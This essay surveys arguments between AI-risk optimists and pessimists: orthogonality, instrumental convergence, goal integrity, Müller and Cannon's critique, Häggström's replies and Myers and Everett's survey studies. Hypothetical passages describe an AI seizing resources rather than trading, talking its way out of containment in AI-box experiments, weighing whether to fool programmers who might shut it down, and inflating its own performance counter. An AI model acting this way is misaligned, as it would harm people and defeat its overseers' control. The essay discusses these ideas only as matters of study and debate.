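The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström disputes a different part of the optimists' argument, the assumption that a dangerous AI would have to understand us. His paper *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument* (2021) lists Pinker's book among works that take AI's lack of common sense as a sign that human-level AI is far off. One popular example of this lack was an automatic camera at a football match that followed a bald linesman's head instead of the ball.

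Häggström answers that "common sense" tends to mean whatever people still do better than machines, so we will be able to find failures of common sense in AI until it catches up with us. By the same reasoning, our weakness at chess compared with machines would show that we lack common sense. He also doubts that an AI would need to match us at everything before it could take power. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a maze, and every human soon notices that a box in a corner is stuck. One program solved Sokoban puzzles at a superhuman level, apparently without learning this. Häggström says no one has given a clear argument that taking over the world must be different.

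Sokoban has fixed rules and no opponents, whereas an AI trying to take over the world would face people trying to stop it. Häggström himself suggests that language matters more than skill at board games, because much of people's control over the world comes from talking and writing. An AI that took power that way would need to understand people extremely well. So pessimists can say that a dangerous AI would understand us and not care, or that it wouldn't need to understand us, but they can't say both about the same AI. An AI that fools everyone who tests it has to be the kind that understands us and doesn't care.

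On a panel in Brussels in 2017, Pinker advised people not to "build such stupid systems", and he later said that no one would ever create a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips. Häggström replies that the literature on AI risk describes matching an AI's goals to ours as a hard problem with many hidden pitfalls. Even if Pinker is right, our safety would come from engineers' care in choosing the machine's goals rather than from its intelligence.

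### No wish to dominate

Even an AI that cared nothing for our wishes might leave us alone if it had no desire for power. The best-known defender of this idea is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He argues that the desire to dominate evolved in social animals that compete for rank, such as chimpanzees and humans, and doesn't come with intelligence. He says orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly solitary, lack it. Pinker made a similar point in 2014, when he complained that gloomy predictions about AI "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

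LeCun's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine would want to rule because it was intelligent. But it works by separating intelligence from motives, as the orthogonality thesis does. If greater intelligence doesn't make an AI ambitious, we need some further reason to think it would make the AI kind. An optimist therefore can't use the argument to dismiss the worry about ambition and then rely on the AI's intelligence to supply restraint. In the story about the AI that cures every disease, the argument explains why the AI doesn't want to run the government for its own sake, but not why it would refuse to take over if that would get the cures to patients sooner.

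The pessimists' argument from instrumental convergence also does not depend on a superintelligence loving power. Häggström complains that Pinker keeps missing the difference between wanting power for itself and wanting it as a means, and says he explained this difference on the Brussels panel only minutes before Pinker made a mistake by ignoring it.

To conclude that AI is safe, LeCun must also assume that nothing else the AI wanted would make it worth taking power from us. That could be true. Thorstad doubts the step from finding power useful to seizing it, which would support LeCun's assumption. LeCun also expects engineers to give AIs their objectives and build in limits on what they may do. Like Pinker's advice, this would make AI safe through good design, which would still be needed however intelligent the AI became.

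### Would a wise agent rather trade?

Optimists also argue that even an ambitious AI would show restraint, because fighting is wasteful and an agent intelligent enough to see this would trade with us instead. Economists can show that trade may benefit both sides even when one is better at everything.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a day an AI can design 100 machines or inspect 100 buildings, while a person can design one machine or inspect ten buildings. For each building inspected, the AI gives up one design and the person gives up a tenth of a design. If the AI gives the person half a design for each inspection, the AI gains half a design and the person gains four-tenths of one, so the AI does better by hiring people to inspect buildings than by doing all the work itself.

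This shows that trade is better for the AI than leaving people alone. It doesn't show that trade is better than taking what they have. Let $T$ be what the AI gains from trading with people, $R$ what it would gain by using their land, energy and materials for its own purposes, and $C$ the expected cost of taking them by force. An AI that cared about nothing else would trade only if

$$T > R - C$$

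Suppose trade is worth $T = 10$ to the AI, taking everything would gain it $R = 30$, and the war needed to do so would lose it $C = 50$. The AI should trade, because it would lose more in a war than it could win. If $C$ falls to 5, taking everything is worth 25, while trade is still worth 10.

Greater intelligence would tend to change these quantities to our disadvantage. A more capable AI would find better uses for our resources, so $R$ would rise, and it would have less to fear from us, so $C$ would fall. It could also build machines that inspected buildings for less than the cost of feeding a person, so $T$ would fall too. The stronger side benefits from trade only while the weaker side offers something worth more than what it uses up. This argument implies that people are safest while AI still needs or fears them, which conflicts with the optimist's need for AI to become safer as it becomes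 more intelligent.

An optimist can reply that a superintelligence could use the resources of the whole solar system, so it would give up very little by leaving us the Earth. But if it got nothing in return, it would still have a reason to take the Earth. If it cared about us even slightly, it might leave the Earth to us, but the argument would again rely on a motive it hasn't explained.

A better reply is that an AI that robbed its weaker partners could lose the trust of stronger AIs that saw it happen, or provoke them into joining together against it. This would give it a reason for restraint, provided the other AIs were strong enough to matter and objected to what it did to us. But our safety would then depend on the balance of power among AIs. Myers and Everett observe that humans rely so heavily on cooperation that ignoring moral reasons would often be unwise for them, and that there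 is less reason to expect the same of AI.

### Moral insight

The most ambitious argument is that a superintelligence would find out what is right and be moved to do it. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that virtue is a kind of knowledge and that nobody knowingly does wrong. Kant grounded moral agency in reason. Myers and Everett also cite the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau for the view that moral reasons by themselves motivate any rational being who recognises them. In the AI literature, Mark Waser argued in 2008 that artificial agents under only mild constraints would converge on certain moral systems. The underlying idea comes from the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who held that an agent contradicts itself if it doesn't respect the basic rights of other agents.

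The optimist has to claim both that there are moral truths for a superintelligence to discover, as moral realism holds, and that knowing them would change what it wanted. Optimists tend to leave out the second claim, which is about motivation. *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) treats moral realism as one of four possible weak points in the theory behind the pessimists' case, so optimists aren't the only people who take the objection from moral realism seriously.

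### Do people expect a clever machine to be a good one?

Myers and Everett tested whether ordinary people infer from a machine's intelligence that it is moral. They ran nine preregistered studies with about 3,900 participants, mostly in Britain.

In each of four pilot studies that asked only about AI, people expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral. The main studies compared a hypothetical AI called OmegaAI with a man called Tom. In one study, 695 people read that experts had found Tom or OmegaAI to be either very high or very low in intelligence or in morality, and then rated him or it on scales from one to seven. Those who read that Tom or OmegaAI was highly intelligent rated him or it as more moral. The difference in intelligence accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in morality ratings, excluding variation due to the study's other factors.

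Another 739 people gave ratings before and after a breakthrough, which was a pill for Tom and an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI. When the breakthrough raised intelligence, Tom's morality rating rose by about 0.2 points and OmegaAI's by about 1.1.

These results could just mean that people expect an intelligent machine to *know* more about morality, which would be reasonable. Myers and Everett therefore ran further studies in which they told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those might be. They also split morality in two. Moral competence meant knowing moral norms, predicting which actions would turn out well or badly, and explaining why an action was right or wrong. Moral motivation meant wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. In one of these studies, 362 people gave ratings before and after the breakthrough in intelligence.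 The average changes, on the same seven-point scales, were roughly these:

| Rating | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

The small rise in trust for Tom could easily be due to chance, and the evidence for the fall in danger for OmegaAI is weak. But participants clearly expected a machine that had become better at achieving its goals to care more about people too, and expected this more strongly of OmegaAI than of Tom. In the last study, 365 people said directly how much they thought the breakthrough would change each trait. They again expected both competence and motivation to increase, but this time by about the same amount for Tom and OmegaAI.

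In that last study, people expected the more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. They may have assumed that it would have better intentions but could do more damage. Across the nine studies, greater intelligence sometimes raised the danger people expected, sometimes lowered it and sometimes made no difference.

Participants in these studies read short descriptions of imaginary cases and may behave differently with a real system. The questions about motivation included one on being unbiased and impartial, which some participants may have taken as a question about accuracy. Earlier work by Koverola and colleagues, which Myers and Everett discuss, found the opposite pattern for humans with artificially enhanced minds. People judged them less moral when their abilities became superhuman.

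None of this shows whether intelligence makes a machine moral. Myers and Everett call the inference from intelligence to morality a "moral illusion", but they accept that more capable AI systems currently tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to developers' safety work, and say that a capable model without such training doesn't show the same agreement. If they are right, people who trust a system because it is clever may often be correct for now, but for the wrong reason. They may also see less need to pay for the safety work that makes them correct.

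## The critics' case that both sides assume what they need

Yampolskiy (2012), a computer scientist who shares the pessimists' fears, made one of the neatest statements of the complaint against them. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, he observed that people fear superintelligent machines because they expect them to be "too dumb to possess commonsense". He called this the singularity paradox. His example is a superintelligence ordered to make all people happy. Any human would know roughly what that meant, but the machine might kill everyone, because then nobody would be unhappy. It might also lobotomise people, surgically fix smiles on their faces, or give them a daily cocktail of cocaine and ecstasy. It would pick whichever method was fastest or cheapest.

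Yampolskiy treated the paradox as a danger to deal with, not as a refutation of the pessimists. He reviewed dozens of proposals, from banning faster processors to merging with the machines, and concluded that the search for an answer was only beginning. He also mentioned one way out, which is to define superintelligence as including ordinary human common sense and conclude that a superintelligent machine would behave sensibly. That conclusion doesn't follow from the definition, because a machine could know what people meant by happiness without acting on it.

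Pessimists therefore have to be clear about what the machine in the paradox lacks. If it doesn't know what people mean by "happy", it isn't superintelligent, and the argument contradicts itself. If it knows but wants something else, the argument is consistent, but calling the machine dumb is misleading.

A pessimist could also say that the machine's abilities are uneven. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes progress in AI as "jagged", since models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the r's in "strawberry". A machine that was excellent at virology but poor at understanding people could be very dangerous. But the same document reserves "superintelligence" for systems vastly better than humans at virtually all tasks. A pessimist who means an uneven machine must say which abilities it has, and can't assume that it could also talk its way past every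 guard.

Critics also object that pessimists often reject a proposed safeguard by saying that the AI would outwit it. Pessimists could say this about any safeguard, good or bad, so critics suspect that they treat intelligence as approaching omnipotence. Pessimists reply that the AI only has to beat its human opponents. In five experiments that Yampolskiy describes, Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a computer and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper, through a chat window, to let him out. He succeeded three times with only human abilities. The other two gatekeepers kept him in, so the experiments don't show that every safeguard would fail.

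### Who makes the charge, and against whom

Few critics accuse both sides of assuming what they need. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, come close in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They complain that utopian and dystopian visions of AI both tend to treat it like a separate species (quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They think that the important question is how much power AI will have to change its surroundings, and that neither camp can answer this by estimating how intelligent it will be.

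But they don't accuse either camp of contradicting itself. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* compares their view with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. They call both views coherent, but warn that mixing them may produce an inconsistent "hodgepodge". They object to the premise of superintelligence, which they think is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

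*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, answers the charge of incoherence. It argues that the same reasoning would imply that no machine could be larger than a human, since it is unclear whether a forty-foot snake six inches wide is larger than a person. Yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger. Intelligence may likewise be hard to compare in close cases, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew. This is a good answer to the complaint that "intelligence" is vague, but knowing that one mind is more intelligent than another doesn't settle how much power the extra intelligence brings.

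The West Coast Stat Views blog post *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) is harsher about both camps, calling their quarrel "essentially a sectarian disagreement" because both expect enormous changes soon and differ only over whether those changes will be good. The shared assumption could still be true, but because both camps hold it, neither has much reason to make the other defend it.

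In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize only the pessimists. They run an AI company, Mechanize, and say critics tell them their work will destroy the world. In their review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables instead of evidence, and that their theory explains every observation after the fact but predicts none in advance. Like Danaher, they compare this way of arguing to theology. In *More Was Possible*, another review of the book, Collier finds premises "that aren't fully explained".

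A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a copy of the Mechanize review was posted, objected to the review's insistence that only empirical evidence could count. The objection is fair in general, since we can show without an experiment that an argument contradicts itself. But Yudkowsky and Soares claim that today's training methods would give AIs goals very different from ours, and it is reasonable to ask for evidence of how those methods work.

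Critics make a similar charge against hopeful claims. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a draft book chapter, questions the idea that we should accept worse climate change in the short term to build a superintelligence that will then solve it. Anyone who proposes this has to assume that the machine will arrive in time, that it will want to help, and that the obstacle is a lack of intelligence, when it may be a lack of agreement about who should pay.

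### Three kinds of inconsistency

A critic who calls the pessimists or the optimists inconsistent might mean that a single argument contradicts itself, that one author's arguments conflict with each other, or that different people in the same camp disagree. Only the first kind of inconsistency refutes an argument, and even then the conclusion may be true, because someone may have a better argument for it.

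*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the pessimists' argument in steps, which makes it easier to look for a contradiction. The argument begins with the difficulty of saying exactly what we want. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found he couldn't eat. It ends with a superintelligence that might predict human behaviour with great accuracy and so defeat any attempt to stop it.

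The argument would contradict itself only if the AI had to misunderstand people and outwit them at the same capability level. It doesn't have to, because Midas made the mistake himself, and an AI that saw such a mistake might still not care. The argument therefore differs from the singularity paradox, even though its AI may seem to misunderstand us at the start and see through us at the end.

Optimists can also contradict themselves. For example, they might use LeCun's argument that intelligence is separate from motives to conclude that an AI won't be ambitious, but then rely on its intelligence to make it kind.

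Barnett and colleagues find a conflict between two of Yudkowsky and Soares's positions. At one point, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they favour making humans more intelligent. Barnett and colleagues argue that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, so would superintelligent AIs that were morally similar to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this, since they deny that the AIs would be morally similar.

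Yudkowsky and Soares say we would get only one try at making a superintelligence safe, because a failed attempt would kill us. After many generations of genetic engineering, enhanced people could also easily defeat everyone else. Yet Barnett and colleagues think it would be wrong to say that we had only one try at making genetic engineering safe, because we could watch the intermediate generations and correct our mistakes.

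A page on the book's companion website, *Are you just pessimistic?*, explains why Yudkowsky and Soares make an exception of AI. They are more enthusiastic than most people about nuclear power, biotechnology and genetic engineering, but they say other technologies don't think for themselves, plot to escape or build more powerful technology. This distinguishes AI from a nuclear reactor, but not from a genetically enhanced person, who could do all of those things. To treat AI and enhanced people differently, they need another reason, such as that enhanced people would start with human motives, which would be a good reason if true. Without a relevant difference, they would have to give up one of their positions, but the conflict alone wouldn't show which one is wrong.

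Disagreement within a camp matters least. Barnett and colleagues complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to", and pessimists do argue in different ways. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts speakers' reasoning about AI risk into chains of steps. In one group of chains, from twelve speakers, a superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for humans. In another, from four speakers, the gap in intelligence alone leaves people unable to control or negotiate with AI, which exposes them to manipulation and abuse. Showing that most AIs would have harmless goals would answer the first argument, but someone who makes the second could still worry about the imbalance of power.

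The critic's complaint is fair only if the same pessimist assumes that the machine is both stupid and cunning. If one pessimist assumes a stupid machine and another assumes a cunning one, it would be unfair to accuse either of believing in a machine that is both.

### From possible to probable

Critics also accuse pessimists of defending a claim about what is possible and then using a claim about what is likely. When someone doubts that a superintelligence would be dangerous, pessimists cite the orthogonality thesis, which says that even a brilliant mind could have terrible goals. That thesis is fairly easy to defend. But they then reason as if intelligence had no connection with goals, and conclude that because humane goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, a superintelligence would almost certainly not have them.

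Philosophers call this kind of move a motte and bailey, after a type of castle whose owner prefers to live in the courtyard but retreats to the tower when anyone attacks. The word "orthogonal" makes the move easier. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as orthogonal axes along which possible agents can vary, and many people who know some statistics take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

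If we write $S$ for "the AI is superintelligent" and $H$ for "its goals are humane", and treat a possibility as any probability above zero, there are three different claims here:

$$P(\text{not } H \mid S) > 0 \qquad\quad P(H \mid S) = P(H) \qquad\quad P(H \mid S) \approx 0$$

Orthogonality implies, roughly, that some of the superintelligences people might build would not have humane goals. If 95 of every 100 had humane goals, this claim would be true because of the other five. It would also be true if only five had humane goals, so we can't use orthogonality to determine which of these situations we are in.

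According to the middle formula, an AI's intelligence is no evidence about its goals. This doesn't lead directly to the formula on the right, though pessimists sometimes write as if it did. If today's methods gave humane goals to 90 per cent of AIs in general, the middle formula would imply that 90 per cent of superintelligent AIs had them too. To reach a probability near zero, pessimists have to show that AIs in general rarely get humane goals. That depends on how people make AIs, not on how many goals are possible.

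Yampolskiy makes this mistake, or comes close to it, when he considers the hope that superintelligent machines will happen to be nice to us. He puts the chance of such luck "very close to zero", given all the non-human minds there could be. He may be right about luck, but engineers don't pick a mind at random, and Yampolskiy himself mentions that they might accidentally build in some of their own values.

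Barnett and colleagues share Thorstad's objection to counting possible goals. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could have many sinister motives, but nobody concludes that the cookies are probably poisoned. A pessimist could reply that we have met many coworkers and no superintelligences. That is a reason to be less confident about a superintelligence, but we still can't tell from a list of possible motives how likely each one is.

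Some optimists likewise start with a claim they can defend, that a very intelligent machine might come to care about us, and then rely on the stronger claim that it would. The first is defensible because nobody has proved that such a machine couldn't care. Swoboda and colleagues quote a 2024 interview in which Melanie Mitchell calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She then says she doesn't believe that a superintelligent system wouldn't care about our values. But this is also speculation about a machine nobody has built, and she gives no reason for it in the quoted passage.

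Other hopeful writers are more careful to say how sure they are. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whom Yampolskiy quotes, says only that "perhaps" the machines will be vaguely like us. The mathematician John Casti expects them to take as little interest in our affairs as we take in those of ants, and thinks it more likely than not that we would coexist fairly peacefully. But the comparison is not very reassuring, because people build roads over ants' nests even when they have nothing against ants.

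### When it is reasonable to be selective

An argument can reasonably assume that an AI has some abilities and lacks others if there is a good reason for the difference. A zoologist who says that a bat has superb hearing and poor colour vision can justify this by explaining how bats live and what their eyes are like. The reason should be one that people can accept without already accepting the conclusion, and it should hold at the capability level that the rest of the argument assumes.

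Pessimists use the orthogonality thesis to justify assuming that a superintelligence has great skill without good values. The thesis is enough to answer someone who says this combination is impossible. They also argue from goal integrity that the AI wouldn't later improve its values, because an agent would judge any change to its final goal by the goal it already had. Müller and Cannon doubt that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in the same sense throughout, but pessimists do give reasons for their assumptions.

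An optimist also needs a reason to assume that the machine will show restraint. He might say that anyone who really understands morality feels some pull to act on it, which would explain why knowledge and restraint go together. People can then dispute that explanation. If he says only that a truly intelligent being would know better, he has restated his conclusion without giving a reason for it.

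### Warnings and assurances

Pessimists can also reply that a warning needs less evidence than an assurance. Someone who smells gas can reasonably ask everyone to leave the building without being sure there is a leak, but should be nearly certain there isn't one before telling people to stay.

How likely the disaster has to be depends on what the warning asks for. Let $L$ be the loss if the disaster happens, $K$ the cost of a precaution, and $e$ the share of the risk that it removes. If we judge only by average results, the precaution is worth taking when the probability $p$ of disaster satisfies

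$$p > \frac{K}{eL}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the disaster would cost 1,000 and the precaution would halve the risk. If the precaution costs 20, it is worth taking when the chance of disaster exceeds 4 per cent. If it costs 300, the chance must exceed 60 per cent. A pessimist who wants more safety tests therefore has much less to prove than one who wants to halt AI development worldwide, unless the loss would be so large that even the cost of a halt is small by comparison.

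Many pessimists think it is, since the loss would include everyone alive and perhaps everyone who might have lived later. But Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A long halt could also delay cures for people who are dying now.

The probability and the size of the loss also have to refer to the same event. Swoboda and colleagues find that writers on both sides use words such as "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. Good evidence of a 10 per cent chance that AI will help someone cause a terrible epidemic isn't evidence of a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone.

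This difference in burden is about when to act, and it doesn't make the pessimists' factual claims more likely to be true. MIRI's leaders still have to defend their figure of more than 90 per cent, even though a much lower one might justify many of the same policies. The optimist doesn't always carry the heavier burden, either. If he claims only that a superintelligence might be kind, and that 90 per cent is therefore too high, he doesn't have to show that we would be safe.

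### Does each side just tell stories?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their companion site that the truth isn't probably somewhere in between just because pessimists have frightening stories and optimists have cheerful ones. Their example is a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. One person could write hundreds of stories about how this came about, and another could write hundreds in which it didn't happen, but we wouldn't conclude that its chance was about a half. The outcome is so specific that we shouldn't expect it unless the most powerful forces in the world were trying to bring it about.

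Yudkowsky and Soares think a good future with superintelligence is similarly specific, since each hopeful story follows one narrow path among many. They add that even a reader who can't get beyond fifty-fifty has more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response.

They are right that counting stories is a bad way to estimate a probability. But an outcome's specificity doesn't settle how likely it is either. Almost every way of arranging a thousand tons of steel fails to make a bridge, yet engineers who set out to build bridges usually succeed. The whale argument includes an exception for outcomes that powerful forces are trying to achieve. Unlike eight purple whales, AI that is good for people is an outcome many AI developers are trying to achieve.

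The argument therefore needs another premise, which the site supplies, that current methods give people very little ability to choose what sort of future an AI will steer towards. If that is true, the developers' good intentions won't help much, and the comparison with the whales is fair. Otherwise, a good outcome may be no more surprising than a bridge that stays up.

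## Does the argument for danger use one meaning of intelligence?

The case for danger relies on two claims: a superintelligence would escape human control, and it could have more or less any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both, but they think each is true of a different kind of intelligence. If they are right, the case has the same flaw as this argument: feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark. The first premise is true only if "light" means "not heavy", and the second only if it means "pale". The conclusion therefore doesn't follow, and it is false because crows have black feathers.

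Müller and Cannon set out the case for danger like this:

1. *Singularity claim*: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control.
2. *Orthogonality thesis*: any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. *Conclusion*: superintelligent AI poses a risk of human extinction.

Defenders of the singularity claim usually imagine something like a human mind, only much better. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence, and in humans it includes thinking about which goals are worth having. Defenders of orthogonality mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. Some say so openly. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a defence of the thesis, suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence".

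A pessimist might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so anything true of instrumental intelligence is also true of general intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that orthogonality would then hold only for the instrumental part of the AI's mind. That part could serve any goal, but the AI would also choose its goals, so it would not pursue just any of them.

### Trying one meaning at a time

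Müller and Cannon therefore try to repair the argument by using the same meaning in both premises. If that meaning is general intelligence, a superintelligence should be at least as able as humans to question its goals and abandon them, since it exceeds us in virtually every domain. A man whose parents raised him to count grains of sand, for example, could ask himself whether this was a good way to spend his life, and stop. Müller and Cannon consider four ways a superintelligence might still keep a worthless goal: it might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but never do so, reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the revision. They object that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so orthogonality would need substantial new arguments.

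The human examples show that a generally intelligent agent can revise its goals, but not that every such agent would. The orthogonality thesis requires only that some would not.

Now suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon discuss a computer imagined by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, whose goal is to play the best possible chess. The computer works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure electricity supply, and that it must survive to play at all. It might study its opponents' psychology, and finally decide that the safest course is to kill everyone. It becomes dangerous only because it considers things outside the game. Müller and Cannon call the range of things that an agent treats as relevant its "frame", and think that moving between frames is a mark of general intelligence.

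Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. Omohundro's chess computer thinks like the general. They ask why a computer that can rethink its problem so broadly wouldn't also question whether winning at chess matters.

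But Müller and Cannon's general never asks whether she should try to win the war. She gives up one aim to serve another she already has, as a pessimist expects the computer to do. Their better example is an adult who lets a child win at chess because the point of the game is for both to enjoy it. But he too may be acting on something he cared about before the game began.

### The thoughts of an improved Go program

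Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved version of DeepMind's Go program, to show how odd the pessimists' AI is. On their account of the argument for danger, the program can think that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its human opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that dominating the world or killing everyone would improve its chances.

There are ten thoughts that the AI apparently can't have. For example, it can't think that playing well is more honourable than bribery, that it is responsible for its actions, or that it should avoid stabbing people because that hurts them. It also can't think that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that some goals are better than others. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that can realise so much would stop just short of realising that it should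 reflect on its goals, and they write that "the line seems to be arbitrary."

Most pessimists have no reason to draw the line there, which would be arbitrary. A program that planned to threaten people would have to know that stabbing hurts. To bribe someone, it would have to understand promises and why people value them. It might agree that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, because an agent with conflicting goals may undo its own work. Pessimists deny only that these thoughts would make it stop. A chess player can likewise see that a move will upset his opponent and play it anyway.

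Müller defended the list when readers questioned it in an online forum. One of its ten thoughts is that maximal overall utility is better than minimal. He said this meant that a world with much pleasure and little pain is better than the reverse. He added that, on the paper's interpretation, orthogonality implies that an AI can't even consider this. That interpretation seems too strong, because Bostrom's thesis is about which goals can go with which levels of intelligence and doesn't limit what an agent can think about.

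### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He considers the four ways a superintelligence might keep a worthless goal and immediately rejects two. It would be able to reflect on its goals, because it can do any kind of thinking that we can. It also couldn't revise its goal and then fail to act on the new one, because AI researchers use "goal" to mean whatever a system acts to achieve, so an AI that carried on as before would not have changed its goal.

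Häggström is unsure whether a superintelligence would often reflect on its final goal. It would think about its instrumental goals all the time, since choosing them well is a large part of being intelligent. People seem to step back and consider their lives more than other animals do, and a superintelligence might do so even more. But he calls this a wild extrapolation and says the answer may depend on the AI's design.

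His case therefore depends on the remaining possibility, that the AI would reflect on its final goal but almost never revise it, because of goal integrity. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it would judge both options by the number of paperclips. If it expects, say, a million paperclips if it keeps its goal and a thousand if it switches, it will keep its goal.

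More generally, let $U$ measure how well an outcome serves the AI's present goal, and let $U'$ do the same for the proposed new one. The AI changes its goal only if

$$E[U \mid \text{switch to } U'] > E[U \mid \text{keep } U]$$

where $E$ stands for the expected value. The new measure $U'$ appears only as something the AI might adopt, and never as the standard of comparison. This answers Müller and Cannon's question about why the AI's reflection stops where it does. It doesn't stop early. The AI completes the comparison, and the old goal usually wins.

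Häggström also thinks that Müller and Cannon use "accessible" in two senses when they say that some thoughts are not accessible to the program. A thought is weakly accessible if the AI can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the AI can also conclude that it is true. Every thought on the list is weakly accessible, since people can consider them all. Greater intelligence can make a thought less accessible in the strong sense. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false.

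He applies this to the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. For a program whose only goal is to win at Go, he says, "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go. If killing everyone would not change its number of wins, the thought is false, and a superintelligent program would be intelligent enough to recognize that.

This is less convincing for the thoughts that use ordinary words. A program that understands people knows that when they say it is better to keep a promise, they don't mean better for winning at Go. It may also agree that killing everyone would reduce the amount of pleasure in the world. Häggström's argument also requires that the program could agree and not care. He makes this point later in the paper, where the program answers "Yes, but so what" after accepting such a claim.

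He suggests that people change their goals more easily than his imagined AI because they are confused about what they want, not because they are more intelligent. The AI has a clear view of its goal and refuses to be distracted. His closest human comparison is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for his next shot of heroin. This comparison creates a problem for his argument, because many addicts wish they could stop wanting the drug, and some succeed.

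### When an intelligent agent would change its goal

Häggström allows one kind of exception. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maximiser and reads its final goal in its code. The captor threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its own goal.

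Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström had already described many cases like this in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (2020). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's.) They say that an AI would usually change its goal only if it expected the change to serve its old goal, it cared how other agents would treat it, and those agents could at least partly see its goal.

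An AI can sometimes do better by changing its goal than by keeping the goal and changing only its behaviour, because other agents sometimes respond to the goal itself. In one example, an AI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, it has nothing to gain by rewarding her, so Alice, who foresees this, treats it badly. If the AI visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking promises, Alice can trust it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good treatment is worth 10 to the AI and it loses 2 by giving the reward. The change of goal then leaves it 8 better off by its original standard.

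In one of the stranger cases, an AI that wants paperclips and expects to meet enemies could change its own goals so that it hates green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, so there would be more paperclips.

Miller and colleagues conclude from these cases that strong orthogonality, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal in any environment, is false. A more intelligent AI would better understand how its goal affects other agents, so its intelligence would influence which goal it ended up with. They still accept weak orthogonality, the claim that there is some environment where each combination is possible. An AI that is far more powerful than everyone else doesn't need to win anyone's trust, so it can keep its original goal. Many equally capable AIs competing to survive might all end up with almost the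 same goal, one suited to influencing their rivals.

Müller and Cannon are therefore right that an intelligent agent could have reason to revise its final goal. But in these cases it does so because of what other agents can do to it or for it, not because it has discovered a worthier aim. The single dominant AI that Bostrom fears has the least reason to change. Miller and colleagues say that their analysis does not weaken the arguments that AI is dangerous.

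Their paper does contain one hopeful case. It opens with a story in which programmers consider turning off an AI that makes paperclips. The AI would prefer to fool them, but it calculates that they would probably catch it. So it actually gives weight to their wishes, and later to the welfare of humanity, and it still cares about people when it becomes powerful enough to ignore them. This works only if the programmers can see its goal, or are at least good at detecting a fake, while they can still turn it off.

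### Does Häggström define the problem away?

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors put a version of Müller and Cannon's question to Häggström, asking why the paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was better by some more fundamental measure, and switch. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal had never been to make paperclips, but to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

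Miller and colleagues treat another kind of case the same way. An AI might have an internal counter that records how well it is doing its job, and discover that it can raise the count without doing the job. They say that we would then have been wrong about its final goal, which was always to raise the count.

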